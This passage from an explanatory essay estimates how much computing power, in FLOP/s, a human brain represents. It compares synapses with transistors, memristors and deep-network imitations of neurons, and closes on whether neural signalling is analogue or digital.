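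For a brain with 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, the choice of unit has these consequences:

| What one synaptic event is worth | What the brain is worth |
| --- | --- |
| One FLOP | 1 H100 |
| One transistor switching, if 1% of the chip's transistors switch per tick | 1/1,400 of an H100 |
| One transistor switching, if all of them switch every tick | 1/144,000 of an H100 |

The last row is roughly a hundred-thousandth of an H100, or about 560,000 transistors. That is fewer than half as many as in Intel's 486, a 1989 personal computer processor. That fraction of an H100 would run much faster than a 486, at about 7 billion FLOP/s. But Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, 10¹⁴ calculations a second, is about 14,000 times higher, and his is one of the lower estimates. Equating synaptic events literally with transistor switchings therefore gives the brain far less computing power than even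 the low estimates do.

### Synapses made from one or two devices

Some engineers have nevertheless built artificial synapses from a single transistor. A digital multiplier needs so many transistors because it represents numbers as digits and uses each transistor only as a switch. But the current through a transistor can also vary smoothly, so a single transistor can multiply. If the input is a voltage and the weight is the transistor's conductance, meaning how easily it passes current, then the current is their product. When several transistors feed into one wire, their currents add up, so the circuit performs a multiply-accumulate without logic gates.

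*Single Transistor Learning Synapses* (Hasler, Diorio and colleagues, 1994) describes a transistor with a floating gate, an insulated piece of conductor that holds electric charge. The charge controls how well the transistor conducts, and it remains when the power is off. The transistor stores a weight, multiplies the input by it, and can change it according to a learning rule. One such rule is Hebbian, which strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active together.

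The same group refined the device in *A single-transistor silicon synapse* (1996), by Diorio, Hasler, Minch and Mead. The size of each change in the weight depended on the weight's present value and the transistor's voltages, so the physics of the device supplied the learning rule. The group tested learning in a prototype array designed to compute an output and update its weights at the same time. The device reproduces a synapse's lasting weight and one way of changing it, but not the random failures to release neurotransmitter or the changes in strength that fade within seconds. An array also needs surrounding circuits to supply the right voltages and to act as neurons. Diorio acknowledges on his web page that a single device does not completely model a synapse.

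A more recent design uses an ordinary transistor. In *Synaptic and neural behaviours in a standard silicon transistor*, Pazos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) left the silicon beneath the transistor's channel unconnected instead of grounding it, as chips normally do. Charge then builds up there and changes how well the transistor conducts. They could raise and lower the conductance through as many as 14 distinct levels with short voltage pulses. The conductance then drifted back over 1 to 100 milliseconds, much like the short-term changes in real synapses. Different pulses trapped some charge in the insulating layer, and at least six levels lasted for nearly three hours without power, though some changes in the brain last for years.

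The transistor could also imitate a neuron by accumulating input and then firing abruptly. The team added a second transistor for this, partly because the electrical resistance of the silicon varied from chip to chip, and partly to switch the cell between acting as a neuron and as a synapse. Laboratory instruments supplied the pulses and read the results. The team did not build a network, which would need a lot of custom circuitry around the cells. They reviewed earlier technologies and found that it has always taken at least seven years to get from a first artificial neuron or synapse to a first working network.

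Pazos and colleagues compare their device with conventional designs that use "at least 18 [transistors] per neuron and six per synapse". The six transistors form a standard one-bit memory cell, so the count covers storing a weight that is either on or off, but no arithmetic. *Single-transistor-based electronic neurons and synapses*, the team's summary of the work, explains that conventional digital designs also rely on adders, comparators, and large look-up tables for anything that changes over time.

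Memristors can hold finer weights. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it and persists when the power is off. New Atlas reports on one that Babak Bakhit and others at the University of Cambridge made from hafnium oxide with added strontium and titanium. In most oxide memristors, tiny conducting filaments form and break somewhat at random. The Cambridge device instead changes the height of an energy barrier at an internal junction, which makes it more predictable. It showed hundreds of stable levels, comparable to an 8-bit weight. It also reproduced spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the change in a synapse's strength depends on which neuron fired first and by how many milliseconds. The article doesn't report a working network or random failures of transmission. Making the device currently requires temperatures of around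 700 °C, too hot for standard chip manufacturing.

A memristor needs other parts around it. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual layout as a grid, with inputs on the rows, outputs on the columns, and a memristor at each crossing. Each weight that can be positive or negative takes two memristors, and every column needs an amplifier. Current also leaks through neighbouring memristors, which limits a plain grid to a few hundred rows and columns. To get past that limit, designers can link several grids or add a transistor or another switch at each crossing.

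This overhead doesn't necessarily add much per synapse. A grid of 300 by 300 memristors holds 45,000 signed weights. If the amplifier and neuron circuit for each column used 100 transistors, that would add less than one transistor per weight. Circuits for programming the weights and for converting currents into digital numbers would add more. The wiring may be a harder problem. Markovic and colleagues give an average of 10,000 synapses per neuron in the brain, which they consider impossible to reproduce with current electronics.

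A handful of devices can store a weight and multiply by it, and most of the two thousand transistors in the digital multiplier are there to make the arithmetic exact. But these results don't support equating a synaptic event with a transistor switching, despite titles like "A single-transistor silicon synapse", because the transistors in these experiments don't work as switches. They store charge for long periods and pass intermediate amounts of current, which digital chips are designed to avoid.

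Transistors also differ in size. Each transistor on an H100 takes up an average area of about 100 by 100 nanometres. The transistors that Pazos and colleagues used as synapses had channels 500 nanometres long, so each may need as much room as dozens of the H100's.

### A synapse as a microprocessor

In Stanford Medicine's *New imaging method developed at Stanford reveals stunning details of brain connections* (2010), Stephen Smith, a professor of molecular and cellular physiology at Stanford, called a synapse "more like a microprocessor" than an on/off switch because it both stores and processes information. He said that one synapse may contain on the order of 1,000 molecular-scale switches, and that a human brain has more switches than all the world's computers and internet connections.

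The remark accompanied a study that Smith's group did to demonstrate array tomography. In this method, researchers cut brain tissue into very thin slices, label particular proteins with fluorescent molecules, and combine the images into a three-dimensional picture. The group found differences among synapses that scientists had assumed were identical. But array tomography only shows where the labelled proteins are. It does not show how many switches a synapse has or what they compute. *Bringing synapses into focus*, a review, reports that researchers have used the method to identify up to 18 markers in the same tissue, far fewer than 1,000.

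The number more likely refers to proteins. Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, describing the same work, mentions "perhaps 1,000 different proteins acting as molecular switches" in each synapse. That is fairly close to the number of kinds of protein in a synapse, which *Sub-synaptic, multiplexed analysis of proteins reveals Fragile X related protein 2* puts in the hundreds. But it doesn't give the number of switches, because there can be many copies of each kind, and some of the proteins hold the synapse together or keep it supplied instead of switching anything. Five years after Smith's remark, he and his co-authors still wrote, in *Knowing a synapse when you see one* (Burette, Collman and colleagues, 2015), that the characteristics of individual synapses had "largely eluded quantitative study" with the imaging methods available.

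Even if a synapse does have 1,000 switches, that is few for a microprocessor. Intel's first, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the 8-bit multiplier above has 1,872. The comparison with all the world's computers also fails. At 1,000 switches per synapse, a brain would have 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ switches. Ordinary computer memory uses one transistor per bit, so a billion personal computers with a gigabyte each, a modest estimate for 2010, would have more than 8 × 10¹⁸ transistors in their memory alone.

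Smith was right that a synapse, unlike a simple switch, has internal machinery and keeps a record of its past. But his figure counts parts, and we can't convert it into operations without knowing how many of those parts change when a spike arrives and whether the changes affect the signal. Many might act over hours, or only maintain the synapse. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone, a scientist whom Carlsmith consulted, says that thousands of FLOPs per spike through a synapse would be very strange. A microprocessor could easily perform thousands of operations on a single input, so on his view the comparison is misleading about the amount of computation, even if it is fair about the variety of parts.

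### Is there an exchange rate?

Counts so far range from one transistor per synapse to about 100,000. Most of the spread comes from what engineers try to copy and how, so better measurements of synapses would not produce a single number.

| Job | Transistors or other devices |
| --- | --- |
| Store a one-bit weight | 6 in standard memory |
| Store an 8-bit weight | 48 in standard memory |
| Store a weight and multiply by it, in analogue form | 1 transistor or 2 memristors, plus shared circuits |
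| Store an 8-bit weight and add it to a 24-bit total | about 720 |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers | about 1,900 |
| Do a full synaptic operation, by one informal estimate | 10,000 to 100,000 or more |

The number of transistor-cycles per operation can vary even on one chip. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit halves the number from 144,000 to 72,000, with the same transistors and clock speed.

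If a synapse were equivalent to 720 transistors, a single synapse should also be able to replace 720 transistors. Horner and Kühn estimate that a neuron needs about 100 nearly simultaneous spikes to fire. A neuron with 50 synapses carrying one input and 50 carrying the other could therefore act as an AND gate, firing only when both inputs were active. This uses 100 synapses to do the work of six transistors, or about 17 synapses per transistor. Each part is bad at the other's job, so it takes many of one to imitate the other. Both figures count the parts needed for that imitation and don't measure how much useful computation the original part was doing.

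An engineer can still work out how many transistors do the work of a synapse for one well-defined job. If a spike only adds an 8-bit weight to a total, one addition is enough, and the chip's design determines how many transistors that takes. Forecasters don't need the transistor count, because chip makers publish speeds in FLOP/s. But they must separately estimate how many FLOPs a synaptic event needs, which depends on what the spike does to the receiving neuron.

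## Does a synapse do more than multiply and add?

Real synapses do more than the simplest model, which needs only one addition per synaptic event. A process can be essential to the brain and still take little compute to copy, so a forecaster needs to know how many FLOPs each extra process would add. That depends on how often a program has to compute the process. If a synapse receives one spike a second, a process that takes one FLOP per spike adds one FLOP a second, while one that takes one FLOP per millisecond adds 1,000.

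### What the simple model leaves out

Unreliable release is probably the process that takes the least computation to add. A program can model it as a coin flip for each spike, which takes only a few FLOPs. Some synapses have several release sites, so the number of vesicles released varies like the number of heads in several coin tosses. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that a program could approximate this with little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in some more complicated way, which would take more computation to model.

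A synapse's strength also rises and falls over fractions of a second. A burst of spikes uses up vesicles, which weakens later signals (depression), while calcium left over from recent spikes makes release more likely (facilitation). A program can model depression by storing one number for the supply of vesicles. When a spike arrives, the program calculates how much the supply has recovered since the last spike, scales the weight to match, and subtracts what the synapse releases. This takes about 15 FLOPs if computing the exponential recovery takes ten, and facilitation takes about 15 more. The program doesn't need to update the synapse between spikes, because it can calculate the whole recovery when the next one arrives.

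The effect on the receiving neuron takes time too. Channels open and close over several milliseconds, so the current rises and fades, and spikes can add up if they arrive close together. In 2010 Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per event for a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith was not sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but two FLOPs per millisecond would give that number. Two of the experts he interviewed thought a model could summarise these currents fairly easily or leave them out.

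If the currents from 1,000 synapses all fade at the same exponential rate, their total fades at that rate too, so a program can keep one running total instead of tracking each current separately. Each event then requires one addition, and the fading requires one multiplication per time step for the whole neuron. This saves less computation for NMDA receptors, because their current depends on the local voltage, which differs from one part of a dendrite to another.

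The computation needed for lasting plasticity is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith tentatively puts a Hebbian rule at 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. If a synapse needs an update only when a spike arrives or the receiving neuron fires, and each happens once a second, the rule takes at most 10 FLOPs a second. If it has to run every millisecond, it takes 3,000 to 5,000 FLOPs a second.

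Some theorists think a synapse needs more than one stored number, because a single weight that changes easily also loses old memories easily. In Benna and Fusi's 2016 model, each synapse has several linked variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith guesses that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with one variable. In one test, researchers added 30 variables per synapse and their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long.

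The growth and loss of synapses add almost nothing to the computation needed per synapse, because they are rare. In one study of adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines disappeared over two weeks and a similar share formed. Even if simulating each change took a million FLOPs, the average would be under 0.1 FLOP per synapse per second.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that can transform the activity of a neural circuit, but many act slowly and on many cells at once. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single vesicle of neuropeptides, which are among the larger neuromodulators. If a neuromodulator made every synapse in a region 20% stronger, a program could store that factor once and multiply each weight by it, which adds one FLOP per event.

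Electrical synapses could require more computation than their numbers suggest. They let current pass directly between neurons, and one expert told Carlsmith that a model can update them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, an electrical synapse would need as many updates as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike a second. Carlsmith doubts that electrical synapses would add much to the total computation, mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

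### Rival budgets

If a program can do all this work when spikes arrive, the total is a few dozen FLOPs per event, or nearly 100 if we include Sarpeshkar's 40 for the changing current. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100. But Carlsmith chose the upper figure partly to cover Sarpeshkar's 40, and nobody measured it.

Sarpeshkar's own budget was one FLOP for the multiplication, 40 for the changing current and at least 10 for learning, or roughly 50 per event. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and five spikes a second:

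2.4 × 10¹⁴ × 5 × 50 = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

He called this a lower bound for the brain, which is hard to justify. If synapses can share a running total, most of the 40 FLOPs are unnecessary. Five spikes a second is also well above what Lennie's energy figures allow, and at one spike a second the estimate would be 1.2 × 10¹⁶.

In 2005, Kurzweil assumed 1,000 calculations per event and about 100 events per synapse per second, which comes to about 100,000 calculations per synapse per second.

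Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, and David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, give their estimates per second instead. Byrnes guesses about 1 FLOP per synapse per second, while davidad guesses about 1,000. In a reply to Byrnes on X, davidad estimated that each compartment of a neuron has something like ten interacting variables that change about 100 times a second in ways that matter, which makes about 1,000 updates per second.

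| Budget | FLOPs per synaptic event | FLOPs per synapse per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes | 1, at one spike a second | about 1 |
| Carlsmith | 1 to 100 | 0.1 to 100, at 0.1 to 1 spike a second |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | at least 50 | at least 250, at five spikes a second |
| davidad | 1,000 at one spike a second, 10,000 at one every ten seconds | about 1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1,000 | about 100,000 |

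Kurzweil and davidad both give the figure "a thousand", but Kurzweil's budget per second is 100 times larger. With 10¹⁴ synapses, Byrnes's and davidad's guesses give 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, both within Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. These estimates aren't entirely independent of Carlsmith's, since he interviewed davidad for his research.

Much of the disagreement is about learning. davidad said his figure would be much lower if it covered only running a trained brain. The slower chemistry inside neurons could affect what the brain learns from a thought, though people often dismiss it because it can't affect the thought itself, which takes a fraction of a second. This is a fair point, but davidad's ten variables and 100 updates are guesses. If the variables mattered only for the first tenth of a second after each spike, his method would give 100 FLOPs per event, the top of Carlsmith's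 range.

### When inputs interact on a dendrite

All the estimates so far assume that each synapse's effect can be calculated separately and then added to the rest. This assumption often fails in real dendrites, where the effect of an NMDA receptor depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, these were five to ten times as frequent as the spikes that neurons sent down their axons.

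Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a somewhat more complicated model could capture much of this. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, they needed a two-layer artificial network to predict a simulated neuron's output. The first layer represented the dendrites and the second represented the cell body, which determines whether the neuron fires. Carlsmith reports that this network explained 94% of the variation in the neuron's response, compared with 82% for a one-layer network.

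Some dendrites can do a calculation that the simple model of a neuron can't. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a dendrite that produces a calcium spike when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. This is the logical function XOR. A neuron that only adds its inputs can't compute it, because if each input alone reaches the threshold, the two together must too. On a chip, four NAND gates compute XOR with 16 transistors.

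Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that a dendrite's branching shape limits how much all this can cost. If each branch adds up its inputs and applies some simple function to the total, there can't be more of these functions than inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP per addition and ten for each function:

- Without branches, the neuron costs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs.
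- With ten branches of 100 inputs, the branches cost 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs and the cell body another 20, for a total of 1,120.

The branches add only 11%. Even if every input had its own function, the cost would rise only about elevenfold.

But these sums include an addition for every input at every time step, even when no spike arrives. If the 1,000 inputs each receive one spike a second, only one spike arrives in a typical millisecond, and a program that counts events does one addition. Recalculating a hundred branches every millisecond would take about 1,100 FLOPs, roughly a thousand times as many. A program could recalculate only the branches that have recently received a spike, but an NMDA current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so one spike might require 50 recalculations at 11 FLOPs each. That is 550 FLOPs, which is between Carlsmith's 100 and Kurzweil's 1,000.

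Several experts told Carlsmith that a few branches would probably be enough. One of them recalled estimates by Mel of around five.

### A deep network to imitate one neuron

The best-known evidence that much more computation is needed comes from a study at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how large an artificial network had to be to imitate one neuron. They used an existing simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex, rather than recordings from a living cell. The simulation divides the cell into many compartments and includes 12 kinds of ion channel in the dendrites.

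They first tried the method on a much simpler model neuron, which adds its inputs, lets the total fade, and fires when it reaches a threshold. An artificial network with a single hidden unit could predict to within a millisecond when this neuron would fire. (A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it.) So the method doesn't make every neuron look complicated.

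For the layer 5 neuron, they fed random spikes into the simulated synapses and recorded the simulated voltage and output spikes. They then trained networks to predict the output from the input. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer failed, even when they were large. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a moving window of recent input. This network had seven layers of 128 channels each, where a channel is roughly one unit.

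This network explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. It also scored 0.991 for predicting spikes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that for a millisecond with a spike and one without, each picked at random, the network would give the first a higher probability of a spike 99.1% of the time. The test is less demanding than it sounds, because a neuron is silent for the vast majority of milliseconds, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce several a second.

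Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, leaving the faster AMPA receptors. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could now imitate it about as well, explaining 95% of the variation in voltage. So most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors, which make inputs interact. The neuron's branches and other ion channels remained, and imitating them still took more than the single unit that had been enough for the simple model.

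A smaller experiment, which simulated one branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses, helps to explain why. A network with four hidden units could predict the branch's effect on the cell body. One of the units responded most to inputs that arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, whereas a program that adds nine fixed weights gives the same answer whatever the order.

The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network needs five to eight layers. ELSC, the researchers' own brain research centre, reports in *In the Spotlight* that simulating one cortical neuron took about 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons". The seven-layer network has 7 × 128 = 896 such units.

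Carlsmith worked out what that network would cost to run. It has 1,278 synaptic inputs, and each layer looks at 35 time steps:

- First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond.
- The other six: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million.

Rounded up, that is 10 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. If each input received one spike a second, each synaptic event would take over ten million FLOPs, at least 100,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. A whole brain of such neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

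Some of this computation is easy to avoid. At one spike a second, nearly all of the first layer's multiplications are by zero, and a program that skipped them would do about 60% less arithmetic overall. But each event would still take more than five million FLOPs.

### Smaller imitations and human neurons

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their network's size was only an upper bound. They had tried two types of network, and a smaller network of another type might work. They released their data so that others could look for one.

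In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues (2023) describe a smaller model, the ELM neuron, which they designed with the biology in mind. It has memory units that fade at different speeds, and a small network with one hidden layer that combines them with the incoming spikes. A version with a few thousand parameters accurately matched the spikes of a detailed layer 5 neuron model at millisecond resolution, while the earlier type of network had needed millions.

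If an ELM neuron has 5,000 parameters and uses each in one multiply-accumulate per millisecond, it needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s. That is 2,000 times less than the seven-layer network, so most of that network's computation came from its design rather than from the neuron, and a better design might need even less. But with the same 1,278 inputs, at one spike a second each, the ELM neuron would still need about 8,000 FLOPs per event, far more than one. A whole brain would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

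A rat's neuron may also be simpler than a person's. Segev, London, Ido Aizenbud and others later compared the two in a preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. According to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, they took detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons and trained an artificial network of the same design to imitate each one. The worse the network did, the higher the neuron scored on their Functional Complexity Index.

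The human neurons scored higher. AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, a press release about the work, describes human cortical neurons as significantly more complex than "those of other mammals", but PsyPost's account of the sample mentions only humans and rats. The result suggests that FLOP estimates based on rat neurons could be too low for people. It can't show how much too low, because the researchers kept the network's design fixed and measured how badly it performed.

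*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a modelled human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex can produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. If each spike came from one branch in Amodei's scheme and a program recalculated every branch each millisecond, the branches would need 275,000 FLOP/s for the human neuron and 154,000 for the rat neuron. The species would then differ by less than a factor of two, whereas two ways of imitating the same kind of rat neuron differ by a factor of 2,000.

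### Does the cost of imitation measure useful computation?

The main reply to high estimates is that they measure the computation needed to reproduce a part's behaviour in software, which can be far more than the useful computation the part does. For example, a transistor contributes one bit to a program when it switches. If an engineer simulated the physics of that switch by calculating its currents and voltages at 1,000 moments, using 100 FLOPs for each, the simulation would take 100,000 FLOPs, but the transistor would not have done 100,000 FLOPs of useful work.

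Simulating a whole chip's transistors also takes far more computation than imitating what the chip does. Carlsmith describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a processor that ran at about a million ticks a second in home computers of the 1970s and 1980s. On a computer with a billion ticks a second, the simulation managed 1,000 simulated ticks a second. Each simulated tick therefore took a million real ones, or about 300 for each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors, even without simulating the physics inside them. Programs that imitate only the 6502's instructions, not its transistors, run old games at full speed on an ordinary modern computer.

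Estimates of the compute needed to model a single neuron vary even more widely. All the figures below come from Carlsmith, except the one for the ELM neuron, which comes from the rough calculation above.

| Program that stands in for one neuron | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| A simple threshold function, computed every 10 milliseconds | 100 |
| Izhikevich's model, two equations that copy many firing patterns | 13,000 |
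| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes ion channels but not branches | 1.2 million |
| ELM neuron with 5,000 parameters | about 10 million |
| Seven-layer network | about 20 billion |
| Detailed simulation of the layer 5 neuron | about 10 trillion, very roughly |

The bottom three programs produce nearly the same spikes from the same inputs, but the most demanding uses about a million times as much computation as the least demanding. Their figures therefore can't all measure the useful computation in one neuron. If only the spikes matter, the least demanding program is enough, and the other two have higher figures only because they are inefficient.

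The reply can also succeed when researchers know what a neuron is for. Locusts jump away from objects about to hit them, and researchers think that in one of the neurons responsible, complicated events in the dendrites and cell body amount to a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do that calculation in a few dozen FLOPs without simulating any ion channels. The dendrite that computes XOR is a similar case, since its useful output is a single bit.

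Beniaguev and colleagues went further than their experiment supports when they called a neuron "equivalent" to a deep network. A neuron can't necessarily do everything that a network imitating it can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's other jobs. Beniaguev and colleagues did suggest a good test: training a real neuron to do something such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence of extra computing power. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

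But the simple model isn't necessarily right just because emulating a neuron sometimes takes more computation than the neuron's job requires. We can ignore a transistor's details because engineers designed the chip to depend only on whether each transistor is on or off, whereas nobody designed neurons to depend only on summed weights. To establish that one FLOP per event is enough, someone has to show that a model this simple can do the neuron's job, and for most neurons we don't know what that job is.

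Some evidence suggests that fairly simple models can come close. In a 2018 study that Carlsmith lists, a model that added its inputs and applied one function to the total predicted the voltage of a detailed simulated neuron with over 90% accuracy. The inputs imitated activity in a living brain, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues used random ones. What the model missed might be noise or might be essential, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figure. Nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs while it works, so both studies tested their models against simulations, which may themselves be wrong.

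### What imitation can't show about learning

The emulation reply is weaker for learning, because its best evidence comes from models that reproduce a neuron's present behaviour, and a brain also has to change that behaviour. The seven-layer network imitated a neuron whose synapses stayed the same. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed that learning would change only the weights in the first layer, which represent synapses, but they did not test how those weights should change.

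Suppose two synapses have the same weight today, but one gained it in the last hour and the other has had it for years. They might respond identically to the next spike, yet a week of new experience might erase the recent change and leave the older one intact. A model that matches their behaviour over a few seconds would treat them as the same. To learn as the brain does, a program may need to store and update the variables that distinguish them. Benna and Fusi's model adds these variables.

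Even so, learning may not require much extra computation. AI systems usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly according to how it contributed to an error. On Carlsmith's figures, this takes about twice as much computation as running the network without learning. Several of the experts he consulted favoured a similar figure for the brain. But he also notes that AI training seems less efficient than human learning in several ways. If people learn from fewer examples because their synapses store more than a weight, a program might have to copy that mechanism or use more data to compensate.

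The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels. Ion channels far outnumber synapses, so learning could require much more computation. Carlsmith kept 100 FLOPs per event as his upper figure for learning, and said that our ignorance alone was no reason to expect a larger one. That is reasonable for a best guess, but his range is much less certain for learning than for passing signals.

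### Why inspection isn't enough

Better measurements may not be enough to settle which details matter. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a simulated 6502, a chip that people already understand. They treated it as a neuroscientist would treat an animal's nervous system, and could do any experiment they liked on it. When they analysed the data with popular methods from neuroscience, they found what they called "interesting structure in the data", but no useful account of how the chip processes information.

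If a researcher disables one transistor in such a chip and a game stops working, the game evidently needed that transistor, but it might have been part of an adder, the clock or the memory. The researcher also can't tell from this result whether the transistor's exact voltage mattered or only whether it was on. Programmers can imitate a 6502 with little computation because they know from its list of instructions what they can ignore. Neuroscientists have no such list for the brain, and a complete recording of every channel in a synapse wouldn't supply one.

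A microprocessor is organised very differently from a brain, so methods that fail on one might do better on the other. But Jonas and Kording had perfect access to a small system, which neuroscientists don't have, and the methods still didn't explain how it worked.

Inspecting a circuit is much more useful when you know its job. In the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons produce rhythms that control muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, varying the synaptic strengths and cell properties. Very different versions could produce similar rhythms, so the exact values matter little for keeping the rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that some of the same biological detail helps the circuit change smoothly from one rhythm to another, and that most models fail to reproduce these changes.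 A researcher who tested only steady rhythms could wrongly leave that detail out.

Another way to test whether a neuron's extra complexity is useful, and not just hard to imitate, is to build networks from simpler and more complex neurons and compare their performance. Spieler and colleagues found that an ELM neuron could outperform LSTMs, an older type of network for handling sequences, if it had enough slowly fading memory and enough interaction between inputs.

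*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) applies the idea to whole networks of ELM neurons. Each neuron had a fixed number of synapses. Adding memory units made the neurons more complex, adding neurons made the network larger, and the two could be changed independently. The way each neuron's synapses were spread across the sensory input also varied. As the title states, the value of matching a neuron's connections to the layout of that input depended on how complex the neuron was. So even when the number of synapses per neuron stays the same, their value to the network can depend on what the neuron does with their signals.

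## Is the brain's signalling analogue or digital, and does it matter?

The H100 handles everything as ones and zeros, while the voltage inside a neuron varies smoothly. Some people conclude that no number of digital operations can match what a brain does. Others point out that a spike is all-or-none, much like a 1 or a 0, and conclude that the brain is a digital computer. Both arguments depend on what "analogue" and "digital" mean, and engineers and philosophers use the words in more than one way.

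### What the words mean

Engineers usually call a signal analogue if it can take any value within a range, and digital if it can take only certain fixed values. This definition covers a signal's values and leaves out its timing. Some signals can change at any moment, while others change only at the ticks of a clock, and every combination exists:

| | Can change at any moment | Changes only at clock ticks |
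| --- | --- | --- |
| Any value within a range | Voltage from a microphone | Voltage that a circuit samples at each tick and holds on a capacitor |
| Fixed values only | Light switch | Stored bits in an H100 |

A spike belongs with the light switch, because it has a fixed size but can occur at any time.

The philosopher Corey Maley argues in *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) that this usual definition doesn't fit the machines that engineers called analogue computers. One of them was Vannevar Bush's differential analyser of 1931, which did calculus with moving parts. In a simplified version, a large disk turns at a constant speed. A small wheel stands upright on the disk and rolls as the disk turns, faster near the edge and slower near the centre. If the wheel's distance from the centre follows the value of a function, the number of turns it makes gives the area under the function's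 curve, so the machine computes an integral without using digits.

Everything in that device moves smoothly, but other parts of analogue computers changed in steps. One was a rotating switch whose output jumped from one fixed voltage to another, which engineers used to model abrupt changes. Maley concludes that continuity can't be what makes a computer analogue. He defines a representation as analogue if a physical quantity steadily rises, or steadily falls, with the quantity it represents, down to some limit of resolution. The second hand of a clock is analogue whether it sweeps or ticks, because its angle increases with the time. A machine that represents 34 as 34 volts is also analogue, even if its voltage can only change in steps of one volt.

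Maley's definition is contested. He cites another philosopher, Papayannopoulos, who would call wheels that move in discrete steps digital. But Maley is not alone in separating "analogue" from "continuous". In the abstract of *Brains as analog-model computers*, "analog-model" means that a system's workings simulate mathematical relations in the thing it represents, not that the system is continuous or non-digital.

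### Sorting the brain's signals

On the engineers' definition, the brain has both kinds of signal.

| Signal | Size | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spike | All-or-none | Any moment |
| Transmitter release | A whole number of vesicles, often zero, at random | Any moment, usually just after a spike |
| Membrane voltage | Graded | Varies continuously |
| Synaptic weight | Graded | Changes over anything from milliseconds to years |

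Each of these labels has exceptions. In some neurons of the cortex, cerebellum and hippocampus, the shape of a spike matters, and a wider spike has a larger effect on the next neuron. The graded voltage results from many channels, each either open or closed. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, mention that a synapse has 2 to 20 NMDA receptors, of which only a few conduct at any time.

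Chips are mixed in the same way. The voltage on a wire in an H100 passes through every value between low and high, but the next gate responds only to the level it settles at. As *From Analog to Digital Computing* points out, any physical calculation is analogue to some extent, so it is more useful to ask which differences in a signal affect what happens next. Eric Thomson makes this point in a comment on the blog post *Is the Brain Digital or Analog?*, saying that the signal is discrete if only the spikes matter and analogue if the cell's voltage matters too.

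### What kind of computer would a brain be?

Von Neumann gave a mixed answer in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). The spike seemed digital to him at first sight, because it is either present or absent. But spikes set off chemical changes and muscle contractions, which are graded, and these can lead to new spikes. A chain of events in the body can therefore switch between digital and analogue several times.

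Von Neumann also thought that the nervous system represents quantities by how often neurons fire, so that stronger pressure on the skin produces more spikes a second. He put the precision of this code at two or three decimal digits, or about 7 to 10 bits, while computers of his day used ten or twelve digits. Computers needed the extra digits because small errors build up over a long calculation. He inferred that the brain must work without such long chains of arithmetic.

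The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, written with Sonya Bahar, rejects both labels. The argument runs:

1. Analogue computation requires continuous signals.
2. Digital computation requires strings of digits.
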